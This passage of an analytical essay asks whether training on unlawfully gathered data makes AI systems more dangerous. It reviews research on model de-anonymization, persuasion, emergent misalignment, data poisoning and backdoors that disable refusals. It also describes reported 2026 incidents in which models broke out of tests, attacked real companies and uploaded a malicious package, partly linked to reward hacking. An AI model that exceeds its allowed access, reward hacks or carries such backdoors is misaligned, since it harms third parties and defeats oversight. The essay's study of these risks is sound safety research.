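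These people had never hidden their identities, so they were probably easier to find than someone who had tried to stay anonymous. The agent did worse on real interview transcripts that Anthropic had redacted and published, identifying about 9 of 33 scientists.

Another test by Lermen and colleagues helps show what general skill contributes. They matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles in a fixed collection, requiring 99 percent of the proposed matches to be correct. Comparing summaries by similarity alone found 4.4 percent of the true matches. When a model also reasoned about the best candidates, it found 45.1 percent. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included Hacker News posts but not LinkedIn profiles. Memorized training data may have helped, but most of the improvement came from reasoning about the information the model was given.

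### Recognizing a writer from one text

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that training on people's writing creates a new ability. The researchers gave a model a single text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web access, list of candidates or other samples of writing. The main collection was 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. Hal Daumé III, who had helped run the conference, did the tests himself so that his co-authors never saw the reviews.

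Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of the reviews. It also identified the username behind 31 percent of 1,258 Reddit comments, all posted after its training data ended. It can't have memorized these texts, so it must have recognized the writers in some other way.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on how much of a person's writing was probably in its training data. It identified 69 percent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same Reddit forum in the past year, but 2 percent of those by people who had not posted there. Desai and colleagues also asked the model how well it knew each username, then tested whether more reasoning helped. The results for 216 accounts were as follows.

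| How well the model said it knew the account | Correct with little reasoning | Correct with the most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 8% |
| A little | 8% | 38% |
| Moderately | 70% | 85% |
| Very well | 88% | 89% |

Reasoning helped a lot with accounts the model had a little stored information about, but barely helped with those it had a lot about. It could not make up for a writer's absence from the training data. This suggests that identifying a writer, unlike guessing a commenter's city, depends mainly on stored knowledge of individuals.

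The study doesn't prove this, because nobody trained the same model with and without a particular person's posts, and people who post often may also have more distinctive interests. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) suggests a better test. It describes training models from scratch on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events. Such a model could learn grammar and reasoning without learning which name belongs to which facts. Comparing it with an ordinary model of the same design would show how much the names contribute to identification.

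Even if the knowledge comes from training data, much of that data may have been gathered lawfully. The ICML reviewers were researchers, and many had published papers under their own names and open licences. A model trained only on such papers might still recognize an author's anonymous review. The case for a privacy violation is stronger for Reddit users, who chose pseudonyms and never agreed to let a model learn their habits.

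People can do little to stop a model from identifying them once it has learned to recognize them. Deleting old posts does not change existing models. Desai and colleagues had a different model rewrite the Reddit comments to disguise their style, which reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, from 16.8 to 10.4 percent. Someone who wants to unmask a reviewer can also give the model the conference's public list of reviewers, which the main test did not provide. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, adding the list raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 55 to 76 percent.

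There is limited support for the lawyers' warning about digital clones. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to imitate 565 Reddit users, giving it only each user's name and forum. The model had information about 166 of these users and could also recognize them from their real comments. For 45 percent of that group, it attributed at least one of its imitations to the right user. It did so for none of the 149 users it had no information about and could not recognize. But because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, the result shows that the model can detect a resemblance, not that the imitations would fool a user's friends.

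### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

The lawyers who sued OpenAI in 2023 also warned that the companies could use personal data to manipulate people. To test this, researchers need to compare how well an AI system persuades people with and without information about them. Few early studies did so, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization.

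The most striking figure in support comes from an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025. People debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the result as evidence that personalization is decisive, because it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 percent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this would turn an even chance into

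1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4 percent

However, the figure compares GPT-4 with personal information to human opponents without it, so it combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a person with a machine. GPT-4 without the information also did slightly better than the human opponents, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, isolated the effect of personal data. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers personalized the conversations by putting a participant's opinion and reasons into the instructions, by training models on conversations labelled with personal details, and by training a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average,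 personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point. By comparison, a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling the model to use facts and evidence added another 2.29.

Results in other settings are mixed. Sandra Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this result with the small effects in politics. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that personalized appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals personalized for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones, so inaccurate personal data can make a message less effective.

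In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. Some chatbots could draw on earlier conversations or the user's answers to a personal questionnaire, while others had no information about the user. Personalization affected people's attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. But people came to feel closer to the chatbot and find it more useful mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it had information about them.

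### Two recent persuasion experiments

AI can be very persuasive without a personal profile. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models changed people's political opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

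The researchers did not vary what the AI knew about its listeners, so they did not measure what personal data contributed. Their explanation for its success in changing opinions doesn't involve personal data. The AI wrote far more than the humans and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the change in opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

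Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the manipulation that critics fear. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots secretly argued against their users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, although there was a slight shift on a more sensitive three-question measure. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

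The researchers asked people who already used AI to give these chatbots a document summarizing their preferences. They also used each person's earlier opinion to decide which side the chatbot should argue. Because personalization was available in every group, the experiment can't show how much it added. It does show that a chatbot with access to personal information can still be weak at secret persuasion, in this case mainly because it had few opportunities. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject.

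Personal data probably matters more for deceiving people than for changing their politics. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues had AI agents search the web for information about 101 volunteers and write each one a tailored phishing email, a message meant to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link. About 54 percent clicked, compared with 12 percent for generic phishing emails. The tailored emails may have been better written, so personalization may not explain the whole difference. The agents looked up the information on the web during the task, and a model with no personal data in its training could do the same.

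### The US government's restrictions on bulk data

The US government has also argued that personal data can make AI dangerous. In February 2024 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14117, which restricts the transfer of Americans' sensitive personal data to "countries of concern". One reason the order gives is that a hostile government could use AI to analyse the data for espionage, influence campaigns or cyber operations. Another is that such a government could use large collections of the data to build and improve AI systems, which would then be better at exploiting the same data.

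The Justice Department's rule, most of which took effect in April 2025, covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It prohibits Americans from selling bulk sensitive data to buyers in those countries or under their control, and sets security conditions on certain jobs, investments and service contracts that would give such parties access. Data counts as bulk if it covers more than 100 people for genomes, 1,000 for fingerprints, face scans and precise locations, or 10,000 for health or financial records. The rule applies even if names are removed, presumably because AI makes it easier to work out whose data it is.

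One of the rule's examples is a chatbot trained on Americans' health data that could repeat the data when prompted. A company that sells access to the chatbot in a country of concern can break the rule even if nobody sends the original files. The Justice Department thus treats a model as something that may contain personal data, which is consistent with Subramani and colleagues' findings on memorized contact details.

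This is a serious argument that the data is dangerous, but it gives little support to the claim that gathering it unlawfully makes it so. Before the rule, American brokers could legally sell much of this information to almost anyone. In 2023, researchers at Duke University bought data on American service members for as little as 12 cents a record. The rule also has no general exception for people who consent to a transfer. If an American willingly gave a foreign company her genome, the transfer would satisfy an ordinary privacy rule, but the government would still worry about what a rival state could learn from a large collection of genomes.

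### Amnesty International's objections

Amnesty International connects the danger to illegality more directly. In May 2026 it published a briefing on the models behind several popular AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The announcement, *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026), calls these systems "unlawful by design" because their developers collected personal data from the web on a huge scale, often without explicit consent. Amnesty asks governments to ban standalone generative AI tools, such as chatbots and image generators, built this way.

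Some of Amnesty's concerns are about harm to people's rights, whether or not a model is dangerous. Copying someone's photographs without a legal basis wrongs them even if the model learns nothing useful from the pictures. Amnesty also objects to racial and gender bias in models' output and to the water and energy that data centres use. Licensed text can contain the same prejudices and takes as much electricity to train on.

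The claim most relevant to the danger of AI is that these systems, especially larger models with more training data, threaten freedom of thought by shaping people's beliefs. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found some support for this. A tenfold increase in the computing used for training made models about 1.6 points more persuasive, but giving them personal information added much less. Amnesty also worries that repeated exposure can change people's thinking without their noticing, according to a summary by The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign of a cumulative effect in weekly surveys, though these covered only one issue over eight weeks and can't rule out an effect over years.

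Amnesty's legal claim is also broader than what most courts have decided. It defines unlawful scraping as the mass collection of training data from the web. Read literally, that definition could cover Apertus, the Swiss model whose developers honoured opt-outs and filtered out personal information. European regulators allow some scraping under the legitimate-interest basis if developers protect the people concerned. A ban on Amnesty's terms would therefore remove many more models than those whose developers have clearly broken the law.

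### Who controls these abilities

In all these cases, the danger comes from someone who uses or operates the system. Clearview's program identifies a protester only if an officer uploads a picture. A language model identifies an anonymous reviewer when a resentful author asks it to, and the chatbots in the basic-income experiment argued for a side because the researchers told them to. The operators could stop at any time, as Clearview did when it withdrew its service from Canada.

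Harm from surveillance is different from loss of control, because the ability to recognize many faces or usernames does not make a system resist being shut down. A surveillance system can do terrible harm to the people it watches while working exactly as the police force running it intends. Better control by the operator could increase that harm, because the system would carry out abusive orders more reliably.

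The two dangers could still combine if a system that resisted control used private information to blackmail an employee, or persuaded its auditors to overlook a problem. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention the second possibility, but in their experiments AI's advantage in changing opinions came from producing many claims quickly. Deleting personal data from the training collection would not remove that ability. It would do more to prevent strangers from recognizing a Reddit user.

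## Whether the origin of training data makes a system harder to control

Applied to the model itself, the control premise is that training on unlawfully gathered text makes a model more likely to deceive people, get round restrictions or otherwise behave badly than training on other text would. A lack of permission can't directly cause this, because two models trained in the same way on the same words are identical. But the words can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows, so the premise could still be true if text taken without permission contained more of whatever causes bad behaviour.

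### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on about 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn about them. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

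Researchers usually measure the effect with an AI judge, which scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, good intentions towards people) and for coherence:

misalignment rate = answers below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence / all answers

The rate depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate was 20 percent on eight questions chosen because they showed the effect well, but 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

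Even so, comparisons with harmless training data leave little doubt that the content of the data causes the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and copies of them on good advice about the same subjects. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17 to 35 percent of the time, while no model trained on good advice did so more than about once in 240 answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had already found the same contrast in GPT-4o across eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models and also found that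 harmless training data had almost no effect.

The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only the two largest instruction-trained ones became misaligned in both of two training runs. Misalignment also tended to appear after a model had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven runs that produced it, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill. Bad advice seems to cause misalignment more readily than insecure code, since Vetter and colleagues found high rates of misalignment in much smaller models trained on it.

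One of Betley's comparisons comes close to testing permission. His team kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions, so the same code had a different effect when the user had openly asked for it. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later found that GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the questions resembled the classroom requests. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero.

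Consent mattered in that experiment because it appeared in the training text and changed what the answer implied about the assistant. An assistant looks malicious when it slips flaws into someone's program, but not when it supplies them for a lesson. Permission to train on a book usually leaves no such trace in the text, since even the copyright page is the same in bought and pirated copies.

None of these results depended on the legal status of the data. Vetter and colleagues note that language models generated every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment through this kind of training. Researchers had requested the harmful examples, and nobody had taken them without permission.

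### Whether scraped text has the same effect

Vetter and colleagues also looked for a source of the bad behaviour in ordinary web pages. They identified patterns of activity inside the models that grew stronger after the harmful training. When they strengthened one of these patterns in an otherwise well-behaved model, 62 percent of its answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that produced the same patterns, and found stories about villains, domination and manipulation, many from blogs and fan pages about fictional characters.

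Training on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. Training on questions and answers that an AI model had written from the same material raised the rate to 10.4 percent, and most answers stayed coherent. Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

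This counts against the idea that scraping gives a model bad intentions. But Vetter and colleagues added the documents after pretraining and lacked the resources to test the effect of including them from the start. They suspect that a model learns about villains in pretraining, and that later training on harmful answers links this character to the assistant's role. If they are right, villain stories do contribute to the problem, but a developer could collect plenty of them lawfully. Many fan-written encyclopedias carry an open licence, and *Paradise Lost* and *Dracula* are in the public domain.

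Harmful examples can also have effects that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, but to 22.3 percent when they asked it to answer in a format that resembled the code. Wang and colleagues had reversed emergent misalignment with about 200 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment could remain after 10,000 such examples, though only at a rate of 0.41 percent and with the code format. A developer who knows what is in the training data can design tests for its likely effects, whether or not the data was lawful.

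### Text about misbehaving AI

The web contains a lot of writing about dangerous AI, from science fiction to research on how systems might deceive their developers. If a model learns from this writing how AI systems are expected to behave, it could become more likely to behave that way itself.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They left one collection of documents unfiltered. They filtered another to remove the roughly 9 percent of documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively. They also added AI-written documents, making up about 1 percent of the text, to two more copies of the unfiltered collection. The added documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one copy and well in the other.

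The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI pursuing its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations from the scenarios drawn from articles, but not from those drawn from a textbook.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
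|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, which made no difference to results on the textbook scenarios. Some of the benefit survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. But the model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one after post-training, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that training on bad text makes an AI system behave badly.

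In the study by Tice and colleagues, the result depended on how the text portrayed AI. They selected documents by subject, without regard to legal status. A lawful collection might even contain a larger share of text about deceptive AI, because researchers often publish papers on the subject under open licences.

It is also unclear how far the effect extends beyond multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the good documents and another copy on the same number of bad ones. After further training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, the two copies still differed in the expected direction on Tice's questions, but by less than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the difference mostly disappeared. In tests where the models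 acted as agents, neither copy differed clearly from a model trained on none of the documents.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* how easily later training can override the effect of this kind of text. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers of trading ships who followed a charter of fair rules even when it cost money. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the second stage with 164 of the examples (2 percent) changed to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13 percent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

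These experiments suggest that a few examples of what to do, given late in training, can outweigh a large amount of earlier description. Companies mostly write such examples, commission them, or generate them with their models. The text they scrape without permission goes mainly into pretraining, where its influence on behaviour is easier to undo.

### Text written by another model

Knowing where text came from can matter even when nothing in it looks suspicious. In experiments on subliminal learning, researchers tell one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes starts to prefer cats, although the numbers contain no reference to cats.

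In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found the same effect with ordinary prose. A model that favoured a particular animal paraphrased unrelated text, and training a second model on the paraphrases raised that model's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Inspecting the text could not have revealed the problem, but a record of which model wrote it might have prompted further investigation.

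This is the clearest case in which origin affects propensities, though the effect may occur only under narrow conditions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Permission makes no difference, because a company's model could pick up traits from a rival model's outputs whether the company had paid for them or used them in breach of the rival's terms of service.

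### Planted text

A developer who copies the web without checking it also gives outsiders a way to influence the model. In data poisoning, an attacker plants text in material that a developer is likely to collect. The attacker is often trying to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, so ordinary tests don't reveal it.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than the percentage. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, though 100 were too few.

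The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest models the poisoned share of the training text was

250 × 1,680 / 260 billion = 0.00016 percent

If the same number were enough for a collection of 15 trillion tokens, about the amount used to train the larger Apertus model, one token in 36 million would be poisoned. Nobody has shown that it would be enough at that scale.

The backdoor in these models only made them produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but does not threaten control. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues put poisoned examples into the post-training of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger phrase appeared. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This backdoor comes much closer to a loss of control, because it could let someone other than the developer switch off a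 safeguard. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another of the pretraining backdoors, so an attack early in pretraining might not last.

The origin of training data matters to safety here because it affects the data's integrity, meaning whether the text is what it appears to be and who could have altered it. Permission to use a text is often a poor guide to its integrity. Wikipedia's text is openly licensed, but anyone can edit it. Google has paid Reddit for its users' posts, which almost anyone can write. A pirated copy of a novel, by contrast, usually contains exactly what the author wrote.

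Some lawful ways of gathering data do improve its integrity. An attacker can't alter a paperback printed in 1995, so the second-hand books that Anthropic bought and scanned are probably among the safest text any developer has used. A pirate library that accepts anonymous uploads offers less assurance, even if most of its files are clean. A publisher that sells a licence can also vouch for its files and take responsibility if they are corrupt.

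But respecting data rights could make poisoning easier in other cases. Fan and colleagues removed websites that had opted out of AI training, and news, science and health sites lost the most pages. Many of these sites employ editors who would notice strange text. Removing them could increase the share of unchecked pages, although no study has measured whether this makes poisoned text more common.

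Developers can record the source and date of each file and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. These records help them detect later changes to text that someone has already examined, but can't show that the text was clean when it arrived. An attack that needs only a few hundred documents is also hard to catch by inspecting random samples. If 250 documents in a collection of a billion were poisoned, a developer who checked 100,000 at random would have about a one-in-forty chance of finding any.

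### Learning from the maker's conduct

A more speculative version of the control premise is that a model might learn that its developer broke the law to build it, conclude that rules don't apply to it, and act accordingly. This could happen even if the unlawfully gathered text was harmless.

Some indirect evidence supports the idea. Betley's classroom experiment shows that a model can learn different things from the same act depending on the apparent motive. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related result by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Their model became broadly misaligned after learning reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The wider misalignment disappeared when they trained the model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character. So a model's reading about the meaning of an act can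 affect what it learns from the act.

In both cases, though, the model had practised the questionable behaviour itself. Reading that a company pirated books is more like reading about the ship dispatchers, and Baines and colleagues found that a small amount of contrary practice outweighed the effect of such reading. It is also uncertain what a model would learn from reading about the piracy, since one that read about Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement could as easily conclude that breaking the rules is expensive.

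None of these studies tested the idea directly. A good test would start with three copies of the same pretrained model. Researchers would train the first on reports that its developer had pirated the books in its training data, the second on reports that the developer had bought them, and the third on reports that a different company had pirated books to train its own model. They would then give all three the same post-training and test them on tasks where breaking a rule would help. If the first copy broke more rules than both of the others, the idea would have serious support. If the first and third broke about the same number of rules, and more than the second, the cause would be training on reports of piracy in general.

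In this test, the three copies would have trained on the same books, and the reports about them could be false. Any effect would depend on what the training data included about the model's maker, not on how the maker got the data. If a company stole all its data and nobody found out, its model would have no reports of the theft to learn from. The press could also falsely accuse a company that had paid for every book. Even if Anthropic trained its next model entirely on licensed text, that text would probably include coverage of the settlement.

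### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The control premise can be compared with these failures. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident and published a detailed analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

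All four incidents occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model had to find secret information on a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

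Anthropic identifies two faults in the models' behaviour. They show biased reasoning, explaining away evidence that their surroundings are real, and recklessness, continuing a task even when this could cause harm. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

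The configuration error can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, so the training did not seem to be rewarding it. In some flawed training tasks the intended solution was unavailable, and Mythos 5 tried other methods, such as guessing passwords or inventing data, while reasoning that the environment was only a simulation. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models are more willing than others to break out of a test environment. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to be more willing to reward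 hack carried out a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs. None of the eight other models tested did so.

Anthropic had also left some safety exercises out of Mythos 5's training. These exercises gave the model an impossible task and rewarded it for accepting failure. Developers suspected, on weak evidence, that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees preferred a version trained without them. The company now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

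Its root-cause analysis does not list the provenance of the training data as a cause, in the sense of either permission or integrity. One experiment gives a better reason to doubt that provenance explains the difference. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with more safety exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both had learned from the same pretraining text, with the same mixture of permissions, so that text can't explain the gap.

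The experiment can't rule out that pretraining influenced both copies. Anthropic's investigation focused on reinforcement learning and would probably have missed a tendency that all its models had picked up from the same books and web pages. To look for such a tendency, the company would have to pretrain models on different collections of text and then give them identical post-training, which would cost far more than continuing from a saved copy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and Anthropic employees.

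## Whether developers who take data unlawfully also neglect safeguards

The neglect premise holds that a developer who breaks data law will also neglect safety. It is about developers' decisions, like those that people at Anthropic made about training and testing, which contributed to the break-ins of 2026. The premise could be true even though permission to use a text doesn't affect what a model learns from it.

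A company that copies books or personal details without asking saves time and money at other people's expense. It might neglect safety work for the same reason, since tests and safeguards delay a product and mostly protect people outside the company. An employer reasons similarly when turning down an applicant who lied on a CV.

How much a violation reveals depends on how often careful developers commit one too:

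odds of carelessness after a violation = odds before × (share of careless developers who break data law / share of careful developers who break it)

Suppose half of all developers are careless about safeguards. If 90 percent of careless developers and 30 percent of careful ones break data law, a developer that breaks it has a 75 percent chance of being careless. If the shares are 95 and 90 percent, the chance is only 51 percent.

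Competition could also lead the same companies to take data unlawfully and neglect safeguards, without any flaw of character. A company that expects a rival to release first has a reason to skip both licence negotiations and an extra month of testing. A violation would then still be a warning sign, but only because it shows how much pressure the company is under. Comparing companies under equal pressure could help separate the two explanations, because if character is the cause, the violators should still be more careless about safety than the rest.

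There is good evidence that competition affects safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of leading AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the rating panel, told the Future of Life Institute that "the capabilities race has become more extreme" and that companies had backed away from earlier commitments.

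Competition explains the data violations less well. It fits Meta, whose managers wanted pirated books so that the company's models could match the best ones. But Anthropic made its known bulk downloads between early 2021 and July 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the commercial race. Anthropic's chief executive wanted to avoid the trouble of licensing, a motive that a company with no rivals could share.

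### Nine companies on one scale

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Index, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Grades range from F, worth 0 points, to A+, worth 4.3.

There is no comparable rating of how lawfully companies gather data, so any comparison has to use cruder measures, such as records of piracy and accusations of unauthorized distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs against the rival's terms). Court rulings in 2025 described how two of the nine, Anthropic and Meta, had downloaded pirated books. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of unauthorized distillation in a joint cybersecurity advisory. The Index covers three of the six.

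| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the Index's survey | Pirated books in a 2025 ruling | Accused by the US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | No | Yes |
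| xAI | F | 0.65 | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No | No | No |

The two measures give opposite results. The companies with pirated books ranked first and fourth, while the companies accused of distillation ranked fifth, sixth and eighth. Neither pattern is strong enough to rule out chance. Of the 36 possible pairs of companies, 4 (11 percent) have a combined ranking at least as high as Anthropic's and Meta's. Of the 84 possible groups of three, 16 (19 percent) have a combined ranking at least as low as that of the accused companies.

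A "no" in the piracy column means only that neither ruling concerned that company, and some companies marked "no" may also have used pirated books. A third measure, whether a company trains on its users' conversations by default, doesn't distinguish between the companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, all nine do so, though several make exceptions for business customers.

The safety scores are also imperfect because they partly reward disclosure. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give the experts more to credit. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure, so a secretive company may be doing careful work that the reviewers never hear about.

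The sample also has no developer with both advanced models and a clean record on data. The builders of Apertus, the Swiss model whose training respected websites' opt-outs, come closest, but they don't aim to compete with the leading private companies. If they turned out to be more careful about safety, that could be because they respect other people's rights or because they face no competitive pressure.

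### Anthropic's two reputations

Anthropic, which presents itself as a company focused on safety, has the best safety grade of the nine companies. It also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books, the largest known copyright settlement. This suggests that breaking data law does not reliably go with neglecting safety.

A defender of the premise can reply that the best grade was a C+. Anthropic got a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks from future systems, and the panel urged it to recommit to a promise to pause that it had backed away from. Reviewers also criticized its "questionable military engagements". The company now regards leaving some safety exercises out of Mythos 5's training as a mistake. On this view, Anthropic has been careless about both data and safety, and its rivals have been worse.

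That reply preserves the premise but makes it less useful. If every leading developer neglects safety to some degree, a data violation can't help anyone identify the dangerous ones, which was the reason for treating it as a warning. The premise would then describe the whole industry, which the Index does more directly.

The grade also came about four years after Anthropic's last known bulk download. A company can hire new people and change its habits in that time, and Anthropic did start buying books. A good test would compare how the company handled data and safety in the same year, but it had no public product to rate in 2021 and 2022.

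Anthropic's case suggests a third explanation besides character and competition. People who believe the world will be safer if their company leads may feel entitled to break rules they consider less important. Data violations could then be as common among developers who care about safety as among those who don't. Nothing in the court record shows that Anthropic's founders reasoned this way, but the possibility weakens the inference from piracy to carelessness.

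### The accusations of distillation

The best-documented recent form of the claim comes from Anthropic, this time as the accuser. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, alleges that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions.

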